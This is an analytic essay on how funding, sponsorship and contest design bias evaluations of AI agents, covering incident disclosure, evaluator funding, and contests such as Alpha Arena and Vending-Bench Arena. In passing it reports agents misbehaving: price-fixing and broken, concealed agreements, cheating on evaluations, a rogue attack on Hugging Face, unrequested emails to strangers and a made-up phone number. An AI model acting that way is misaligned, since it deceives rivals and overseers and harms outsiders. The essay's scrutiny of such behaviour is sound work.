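A developer can reduce its own discretion by writing the reporting rules in advance. On September 16, OpenAI released a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misbehavior. If the framework sets clear thresholds and deadlines, a manager will find it harder to keep an embarrassing case quiet by calling it minor.

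These were security tests, and some of the reasons for secrecy don't apply to a shop. The developers had to warn the affected companies before publishing details that criminals could use. Claudius's logs are mostly about snacks, and removing names and personal remarks would deal with many of the privacy problems. Anthropic would therefore find it harder to justify withholding the shop's logs than records of a breach.

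The difference in disclosure timing is also relevant to shop experiments. Irregular alerted developers in late July, but Google disclosed its case seven weeks after Anthropic did. The public learned of each case when the developer or a reporter chose to disclose it. Google's no-harm rule would also suit shop experiments poorly, because many of their useful findings are mistakes that someone caught in time. Under that rule, Andon Labs would not have needed to mention the $5 MacBooks, because nobody received one.

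### Letting outsiders see and publish

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach. They came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own.

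The investigators begin their report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could remove material and that the investigators did not think the unmarked removals mattered. Few reports on AI experiments disclose even this much. But readers still have to trust the investigators, who could see only what OpenAI showed them.

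Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation* criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes.

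In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) footnoted each of five redactions. Anthropic had given intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for the fifth. METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information, and that the fifth also concerned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to public understanding of the risk.

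In May, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of part of another Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on how they differed. A developer can respond to a draft review by fixing its own report, and the published criticism may then look milder or disappear. Publishing both versions lets readers see what the reviewer first objected to. Andon Labs and Anthropic could do the same with their drafts on Project Vend, which has far fewer secrets to protect.

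Anthropic has been slower than OpenAI to bring in outsiders after its own incidents. On July 30 it said it was discussing a METR review that would include access to all transcripts. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still described the review as planned. OpenAI's outside investigators had published by then. Fuller access may be worth a longer wait, however.

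### Drug trials and factory chimneys

Researchers in other fields have measured how sponsorship affects results. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They collected 75 papers, most of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies, and combined the results where they could.

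Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked, an estimate based on 25 papers covering 2,923 studies. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a conclusion that favored the product.

The sponsored studies scored at least as well as the others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Their favorable results may come from choices that these checks miss, such as testing against a weak rival treatment or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Companies may also sponsor studies of products that are more likely to work. The review compared existing studies, whose sponsors were not assigned at random, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

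One of its smaller findings was that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did, which is useful for reading Project Vend. Anthropic's optimism about AI middle managers may well be right, but it rests on a forecast about better models and tools, so a reader should judge it separately from the first shop's losses.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence, because it changed auditors' incentives for a randomly chosen group of factories. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated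 some of those auditors' readings at the same chimneys. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories also responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

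The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much a central fund would achieve alone. There is also no public evidence of false readings on that scale in AI evaluation. But an evaluator deciding whether an agent "needed help" can be more lenient than an auditor measuring smoke, and nobody checks the evaluator's decision afterward.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could start the fund with money from its founding members. Evaluators would be paid from the fund, so one who criticised Claude would not have to bill Anthropic for their next assessment.

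If the developers' association also chose the evaluators, an evaluator would still have a reason to please the industry as a whole. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by not letting factories choose their auditors. An AI fund could likewise assign qualified evaluators by lottery at a fixed fee and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of tests.

Vending-Bench would be cheap to repeat. Andon Labs paid $810 for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra, so five new runs would cost about $4,050, plus someone's time. Nobody can rerun a month-long field experiment in an office lunchroom, but a second team could check the operator's account against the logs.

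Standards for independence would help evaluators who have no such fund. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence" and describes how its members use them "where appropriate". Under that approach, the developer still decides when an assessment is appropriate. A stricter standard would forbid payment that depends on the result, give the evaluator the right to publish after a fixed period, and list the only reasons a developer may delete material.

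Governments have started to list what evaluators may withhold. A UK AI Security Institute page summarises an article by its Canadian counterpart. The article recommends as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold material that could help someone build a weapon, attack a computer or cheat on the test. A shop run by an agent would rarely produce such material. The main exception would be a trick that still works on agents elsewhere, which the operator could publish after fixing the fault.

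In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see work that never reaches a report, including experiments that a company abandons, so they would address selective publication better than a six-day visit.

Embedding evaluators in a company would not settle who picks them, who pays them or what they may publish. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for months may also come to share its view of what is normal. US bank regulators, who station examiners in the largest banks, rotate the lead examiners every few years partly for this reason. The first reports by embedded evaluators will be a better measure of progress than the pledges if the reports state the terms of the arrangement and mark what the developer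 removed.

### A disclosure statement for Project Vend

Operators can disclose how they work together without waiting for a fund or a standard. CONSORT, a checklist that many medical journals use for trial reports, includes who funded the trial, what other support it received and what role the funder played. A similar statement for an agent field experiment could fit on half a page. The table lists nine items for such a statement, with entries for Project Vend drawn from public documents.

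| What the statement should give | Project Vend |
|---|---|
| Who proposed the test | Andon Labs |
| Which models ran, and who chose them and the dates | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5; who chose them and the dates is not public |
| What the partners paid each other | The agent's instructions mention an hourly fee for Andon Labs' labour; the amount, and any payment by Anthropic, are not public |
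| What a partner gave without charge | Andon Labs provided equipment, software and restocking; what it gave free is not public |
| Who holds the logs, and who may see them | Charts and excerpts are public; the terms of access to the rest are not |
| Who could review or change the report, and what they changed | Not public |
| Who wrote the report, and whether the partner may publish its own | Anthropic; Andon Labs has published a Safety Report that does not name its hosts, but its rights are not public |
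| When the test ended, and when the partners had agreed to publish | Reports appeared in June and December 2025; exact end dates and any agreed date are not public |
| What other business the partners have or hope for | Andon Labs has tested Claude for Anthropic and buys Claude for its own shop; the total value and any plans are not public |

Of the nine items in the table, public documents fully answer only one, who proposed the test. They answer seven in part and contain nothing about review before publication. Anthropic and Andon Labs could complete the table without releasing any customer messages. If neither could edit the other's report and neither paid the other much, disclosing this would address much of the suspicion about their partnership.

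## Whether nonprofit experimenters are more independent

AI Digest, the Sage project that runs the AI Village, could more easily complete a disclosure statement like the one proposed for Project Vend. It sells no models and has no testing contract to renew, and its 2025 funding appeal listed its donors, budgets and the grants it hoped for. But it relies on a few donors to pay its staff and on developers to supply the models it tests.

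### Who funds the Village

In 2024 AI Digest received $550,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for public explainers and demos of AI capabilities, and did not mention the Village, which opened in April 2025. AI Digest asked donors to choose between three budgets for the year starting in May 2025.

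| Budget | Total | Full-time posts | Marketing | Use of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8 million | 2.75 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Growth | $1.5 million | 4.75 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3 million | 6.75 | $100,000 | $90,000 |

These budgets cover all of AI Digest's work, not just the Village. Models account for a small part of each, and under the largest budget AI Digest would spend more on marketing than on models.

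Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave $100,000 to the AI Village, thought donors should give far more. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he guessed that the AI safety field spends around $100 million a year and should give the Village about $4 million of that. But he told a critic that he would probably move his own donations elsewhere once the Village had $400,000 a year for computing.

Other donors gave or promised money. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, expected to give $100,000. Joel Becker directed $71,700 from a budget he allocates on the funding site Manifund, and two other individuals gave $35,000 between them. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $170,000 for Sage from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. With Kokotajlo's gift, these amounts total about $477,000.

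Open Philanthropy's grant investigator had tentatively indicated that it might give another $600,000 to $800,000, which alone would have covered at least three quarters of the smallest budget. If every donor paid in full, Open Philanthropy would still supply 56% to 63% of the total. An evaluator with five equal customers would get 20% of its revenue from each, so a nonprofit can depend more on one funder than a startup does on any one customer. However, Open Philanthropy makes none of the models in the Village and has no product to protect.

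### What the donors hope people will see

Donors can still prefer some results to others. AI Digest wants to become a trusted source during "the intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Eli Lifland, who founded Sage, and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens within a few years. Kokotajlo expected the Village to go viral repeatedly, and imagined viewers realising that agents could in principle replace nearly all jobs.

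A developer wants its model to look capable and safe, whereas a donor who wants the public to pay attention to AI agents may be equally happy with an impressive agent or a frightening one. An agent that spent a year doing mediocre spreadsheet work would not help the donor. Nonprofit experimenters are therefore under pressure to produce striking results, good or bad, and ordinary results are the most likely to go unreported.

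The Village's second goal, to gather 100 people for an event, shows how this can affect presentation. According to Kokotajlo, the agents couldn't secure a venue, found a human facilitator the day before, and ended up in a park with 23 people. AI Digest's report oversells the result in its title, *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, but largely corrects this in the next line, which includes the attendance and a joke about hallucination.

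The donors want different things, which gives AI Digest some freedom. Becker gave money partly to push the project toward science, because he thought other grantmakers, and perhaps the staff, saw it mainly as communication. Kokotajlo worried that viewers would find the agents adorable and conclude that it was fine to put them in charge. AI Digest planned to judge its work by examples of policymakers using it, and to avoid chasing page views.

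### Donors who invested in Anthropic

The Village's two main philanthropic backers have both invested in a company it scrutinizes, Anthropic, which makes Claude. When Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as a participant. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient's money, and their foundation, Good Ventures, lists the Sage grant on its site.

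The same announcement listed the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, as an investor. It is now called Macroscopic and plans to donate up to $100 million this year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Another investor was Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, whose organisation Schmidt Sciences now funds the evaluator METR. These documents show who invested in 2021, but they don't show what each investor owns today or that anyone attached conditions to a grant.

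Sage's donors are also less varied than they appear. In the round that included Sage, Tallinn provided $175,000 for the Foresight Institute and just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs. Manifund reports that in 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, contributing $29 million alongside Tallinn's $34 million. A charity that lists both Coefficient and that fund as donors may therefore get much of its money from Moskovitz and his wife.

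Tallinn's investment in Anthropic does not necessarily mean he wants good news about Claude. His priorities as a donor include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, any of which could reduce the value of an AI company. His interests as a donor and as an investor align on one question, whether agents are becoming powerful, because evidence that they are supports the case for restrictions and may also attract investors.

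Nonprofit funders can also have personal ties to AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, once sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and to update the list every year. Managers can use these lists to keep someone off a grant, but outside readers need the relevant tie disclosed alongside the grant.

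Coefficient went further in October 2026. By default, it and Good Ventures will give all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. This is a good rule, but as Manifund describes it, it doesn't cover shares that a donor bought personally.

Nonprofits that scrutinize AI companies may face a larger conflict of interest in the future. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them, if both companies go public as planned. Giving away 10% a year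 would provide $37 billion. If AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink too.

This argument is about money that has mostly not arrived. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, received a grant from Coefficient Giving, whose funding comes overwhelmingly from Facebook wealth. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) still lists Good Ventures as its largest funding partner, but anticipates a surge of new giving from the AI boom. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That claim will be harder to maintain if Anthropic's staff become a major source of Coefficient's funds.

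### Models on the developers' terms

Even if AI Digest refused every donation from AI companies, it would still need their models. Developers set the price, write the terms of use and decide when to release or withdraw a model. Once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat a season of the Village that used it.

A project that buys access like any other customer doesn't depend on favours from developers, but it can only test models that are on sale. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale. Andon Labs tested the model for Anthropic's system card. The Village runs on models that anyone can buy, so it would have had to wait for a wider release. By the time a model is widely released, the developer's own account has usually shaped what people think of it.

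Restricting access to a dangerous model can be sensible, but it also lets the developer choose who examines the model. The developer may choose examiners for their skill and good security, but even unpaid examiners have a reason to be tactful if they want to see the next model. Early access also requires secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover access, funding and relationships with developers. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use a codename for it.

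Free credits, which AI Digest suggested, would make it more directly dependent on developers, but its appeal does not record whether any developer offered them. A philanthropist could pay instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient for a "compute budget" in July 2026, which is more than the roughly $500,000 that running the Village around the clock for a year would have added to its costs.

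Testers can also depend less on developers by using open models. The Village's participants included a DeepSeek model, according to a charity appeal that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its main models for download, so a tester can keep a copy and run it without asking permission. This protects research on that model, but such research can't show the public how a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI behaves.

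### METR's rules

METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has stricter funding rules than AI Digest has published. METR says on its About page that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

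METR has tightened its rule on donations from employees. In an earlier appeal, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change matters more now that those employees may soon have billions to give. METR's About page does not cover donations from former employees or from a pooled fund that accepts their money.

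Barnes also explained why independence is expensive. METR needs people who can follow the developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments. The developers would like to hire the same people, so METR has to compete with the salaries they offer, even though it refuses the industry's money.

METR does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the providers. Barnes listed free access among METR's "conflicting incentives". Some of this access is for research unrelated to testing the company's latest model, so it saves METR money it would otherwise have to raise. METR doesn't state the tokens' value on either page. Tokens worth $500,000 would be as useful to METR as a cheque for that amount, except to the extent that it needed the money for salaries.

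METR has nonetheless published results that its suppliers would not have chosen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. OpenAI had just launched the model and was competing closely with Anthropic. An evaluator afraid of losing its free tokens would have reported the finding less bluntly.

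### CRUX

Universities are another possible source of independent experiments. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRUX, a series of long tests in real settings by researchers from academia, government, civil society and industry. Its leaders include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who have often criticised exaggerated claims about AI. CRUX deliberately brings together people with different expectations of the technology, so its members may well hope for different results.

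For the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it forgot where it had stored the correct credentials and made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. One of these errors required a person to step in. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent checking whether Apple had approved it. The team told Apple a month before publishing, because the result suggested that agents could soon flood the store with apps.

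At that price, a university can run a field experiment without a sponsor if someone already pays the researchers. Open Philanthropy, Sage's largest funder, recommended $863,143 to Princeton for a project led by Narayanan on a benchmark of AI's ability to do AI research. The grant is a financial tie between the funder and a leader of CRUX, but it isn't evidence that the funder pays for CRUX.

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend that evaluators specify in advance how much human help they will allow, then release and analyse the agent's logs. Project Vend does not meet that standard. The Village comes closer because anyone can watch its agents, though moderators have helped them too.

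CRUX is not fully separate from the experiments it reviews. Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest co-wrote its survey, which includes the Village as one of ten examples. The survey also depends on what operators have published. It says the second phase of Project Vend was advertised as making a profit every week, but Anthropic had claimed only that loss-making weeks were largely gone. It also describes Andon Market as a third phase of the project, although Andon Labs runs and pays for the shop itself. Researchers with no stake in a company can still describe its results more favorably than the company does.

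### Findings that somebody would have preferred not to see

A nonprofit's conduct is a better test of its independence than its list of donors. AI Digest has published a guest post unflattering to Google, *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, and a report on the agents' "errors, hallucinations, and lies". Another post found that OpenAI had the most polite, cheerful and eloquent model. AI Digest also admitted, in the subtitle of a report on agents running experiments on people, that an experimental condition was missing.

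None of the titles on the blog singles out Claude for criticism the way the guest post singles out Gemini. Titles are weak evidence that Sage's funding biases its coverage, and Claude may simply have caused less trouble. Because the Village is open, someone could test for bias by taking a random sample of its recorded hours, hiding the models' names, having people count the false statements and abandoned tasks, and comparing the counts with the blog's coverage.

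Publishing bad news about developers doesn't show that a nonprofit is more independent than a startup, because Andon Labs, a startup, has reported price-fixing by its closest partner's models. A harder test for AI Digest is whether it publishes bad news for its own donors. Reports of incompetent agents in 2025 don't meet that test, since Kokotajlo expected the agents to be incompetent at first. He wrote that most of their plans failed because they didn't realise the limits of their own abilities. Kapoor and colleagues note that the Village recorded loops and hallucinations for much of 2025, then clear improvements from the agents that arrived late in the year. That is roughly what its donors would have predicted.

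AI Digest would not welcome a long period without improvement in its agents. In the fictional timeline at the end of *My pitch for the AI Village*, the agents raise six figures a year from the public by early 2026, enough to run 12 of them continuously. AI Digest could compare this with the real figures, but it would need to do so carefully. The agents made their April 2026 appeal on a forum where many readers already follow AI safety, so donations from those readers would reflect support for the project as much as the agents' skill.

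The Village's most embarrassing episode, in which its agents sent unrequested emails to strangers, shows a limit of independence from developers, which gave the project no reason to be more careful with people outside it.

### Protected access for researchers

A developer can shut out even a financially independent evaluator. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, decide who qualifies.

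The proposal would help researchers who try to make a model produce dangerous instructions, because that work looks like misuse and can get their accounts closed. It would do less for the Village, whose agents mostly write documents, send email and play games. The Village's main obstacles are cost and lack of access to models that aren't on sale, and neither promise would remove them. A safe harbour also shouldn't excuse an operator whose agents bother people who never agreed to take part.

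More money would not give researchers access to unreleased models either. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* a fund of over $10 million from developers and philanthropies that supports independent evaluations and other research. A researcher can win a grant from such a fund and still have no access to the model that most needs testing.

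The European Union's Digital Services Act is a useful precedent. It requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain risks. A national regulator approves the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research. A similar rule for AI could require a developer that gives an unreleased model to an evaluator of its own choice to also give it to one chosen by a regulator, on the same day and with the same freedom to publish.

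Developers would object that each additional tester increases the risk of a dangerous model leaking. They could avoid much of that risk by keeping the model on their own computers and giving testers access through a monitored connection. This would work well for experiments in which an agent runs a shop or a fundraiser, since the tester needs the agent's decisions but not a copy of the model.

### What the funding records leave out

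US charities file public tax returns, so anyone can look up how much a charity like Sage receives in total. The public copies usually omit donors' names, and free use of AI models can be hard to find in them. Kokotajlo mentioned that Sage had run a trial for Cooperative AI, a group that studies how agents get along, but didn't say whether Sage charged for it. Donors' current holdings in Anthropic also matter, but grant pages rarely list them.

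AI Digest and METR could close the most important gap by publishing a yearly list of the free or discounted model use they receive, naming each developer and giving the price an ordinary customer would have paid. The list might be empty for the Village, but that would also be useful to know.

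## What public contests between rival models reward

In a public contest, the organiser gives several models the same task and ranks them. Naming a winner can give that model's developer something valuable, even if the organiser refuses all payment from developers. The ranking is easy for reporters to report and for developers to quote. The organiser also gains an audience for its other business, which may include selling tests, software for trading, or its own models.

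### Alpha Arena

Nof1, an American startup, ran the first season of Alpha Arena from October 18 to November 3, 2025. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall, often with borrowed money. Nof1 describes the rules in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, then chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position. All six got the same prompt and no news, and nobody intervened.

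Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won the Alpha Arena crypto trading contest with a gain of 22%, and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, congratulated Alibaba's team in a post that ForkLog (2025) quoted. Protos covered the same results under the headline *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Focusing on the winner and concluding that the models can't trade are both fair readings, but only the first gives a developer a result to advertise.

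Season 1.5 began on November 20, with eight models trading tokens that tracked US technology stocks. Each model entered four contests with $10,000 in each, for a total of $320,000 across all models. One contest imposed strict limits on losses, one allowed more borrowing, one showed the models their rivals' standings, and one added no conditions. The models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

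The winner had entered as an unnamed "mystery model". In a post quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025), Azhang identified it as Grok 4.20, which xAI had not yet released, and said it had gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results in 28 attempts. Grok's record is better evidence than a single win, but the four contests were not independent because they covered the same stocks in the same two weeks. Grok gained nearly 35% in the contest that showed rivals' standings, so it averaged less than 5% in the other three.

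Days after the win, Musk announced that Grok 4.20 would come out in three or four weeks (Çelebi, 2025, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*). In January he shared a fan's post that called Grok the only model to make a profit, and joked that he could now see a way to pay for xAI's GPUs. *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* (Gairola, 2026) repeated the post's claim. The claim can be true only if each model's results are combined, because two of the profitable results belonged to other models. Grok made about $4,800 on its $40,000, while all the models together lost more than $100,000.

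A developer also risks little by entering a model anonymously. If Grok had finished last, xAI would have had little reason to identify it.

Nof1 also has an interest in the results, though a different one from the developers'. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models can't make money by themselves and need a sophisticated harness and data platform. His company plans to sell ordinary investors a system for building trading agents. SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million investment in Nof1, announced that the contests had drawn over 50 million views and had "validated Nof1's core thesis" that today's models need purpose-built training and infrastructure. The models' losses therefore helped Nof1 make its pitch. Azhang may well be right, but Nof1 also wrote the prompt the models were using when they lost.

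Nof1 plans to test its own models in Season 2, which would make it both organiser and contestant. In October 2025 it said it was close to finalising that season. According to Sina, the season had not started by late November 2026.

### Six equally skilled traders

Suppose six traders are equally skilled, and each one's return over a contest independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40%. A 20% gain is half a standard deviation above the mean, so each trader has a 31% chance of beating it and a 69% chance of falling short. The chance that all six fall short is 0.69 to the sixth power, or about 11%, so at least one trader gains more than 20% in about 89% of contests. On average, the best of the six gains 51% and the worst loses 51%.

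The assumed spread is realistic, since the six returns in Alpha Arena's first season had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. But their average was a loss of 28%, so the example's mean is too high. With the actual average and spread, the best of six equally skilled traders would still match Qwen's gain in a little over a third of contests.

Both calculations treat the traders as independent. If they tended to make the same bets, they would win and lose together, and a large gain by at least one of them would be less likely. In the first example, the chance would fall to 31% if all six traded identically.

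Qwen may have been the best trader, but one season isn't enough to show that. Suppose one trader's true average return was 10 percentage points higher than another's. With the same 40% spread, a researcher would need about 250 independent seasons from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 17 days a season, that would take nearly 12 years.

*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) compared the first season with simulated random trading in the same assets, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Ross found that a random trader would do as well as the leader about 10% of the time. At least one of six independent random traders would do so about 47% of the time. Then the market turned, most of the gains disappeared, and none of the final results looked better than random trading. A developer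 that advertised its lead in late October would have been citing a result that lasted only days.

Other trading contests show the same pattern. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of them. ThinkAdvisor reported that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Each organiser could therefore announce a profitable model, even when most of the models had lost money.

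### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs' contest, Vending-Bench Arena, puts all the agents' simulated vending machines at the same location. In the summer 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could also email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64, so it needed to sell only about 1.6% more bottles to make up the difference.

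Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechFeed, which relayed the same report. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 waited a week to say so. It also set up a wholesale business without being told to and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

The contest ranks agents by money, so breaking a promise hurts an agent's ranking only if a rival retaliates. A real shopkeeper would also worry about competition law and suppliers who talk to one another. Andon Labs publishes both the misconduct and the ranking, but a developer can quote the ranking alone or, as Altman did for GPT-5.5, mention only a rival's misconduct.

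An agent's ranking also depends on its opponents. An agent that keeps its agreements may do well against others that do the same but badly against Sol, so replacing one contestant could reverse the order of the other two. A buyer whose agent will face different competitors should be wary of the ranking.

### Chess and Pokémon

Google owns Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. In August 2025, Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena with a three-day chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, including two of Google's. The models could not use a chess program, and a model that kept proposing illegal moves lost the game. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 4–0 in the final, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third.

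While Grok was still winning, Musk posted that its chess ability was a side effect and that xAI had spent almost no effort on the game. A remark like this makes a win more impressive and gives the company an excuse if its model later loses.

Google clearly did not arrange the tournament to guarantee itself a win. Kaggle also treated the knockout as an exhibition and based its lasting leaderboard on many more games, with every model playing every other, which reduces the role of luck. But Google still helps choose the games, and its models have since done better. When Game Arena added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf in February 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 3 models led the chess and Werewolf rankings. Having an outside committee choose the games and dates would remove an obvious reason for doubt.

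People compared the public Pokémon runs as if they were a race, though the runs had no organiser. Anthropic used Pokémon Red to promote Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, reporting that the model had earned three of the game's eight badges, and streamed a run live. Joel Zhang, an engineer unconnected with Google, then started a stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. In April, Google's Logan Kilpatrick posted that Gemini had five badges and the next best model had three, but acknowledged that the harnesses differed. Gemini finished the game in May, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, celebrated on X.

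The harnesses differed greatly. Zhang's software extracted information from the game's memory and gave Gemini a map of the places it had explored. Gemini could also call on separate agents to help it find a route. Zhang asked people not to treat the run as a benchmark, because Claude and Gemini had different tools and received different information. Finding out which model played better would have required giving the map to both models or to neither.

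### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players, and developers often quote those ratings when they launch a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., April 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many private variants of a model and reveal only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells competing models and so had an interest in the ranking. But Willison noted that people had already been dissatisfied with the arena for some time.

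Private testing lets a developer benefit from luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. If chance alone gave ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points above its true rating on average. Real variants also differ, so a developer can pick the one voters like most, even if it releases a different one.

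Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick shows how misleading an advertised arena ranking can be. The company advertised a second-place rating of 1,417 for what it labelled an experimental chat version. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The arena's organisers said Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers, and they updated the policy.

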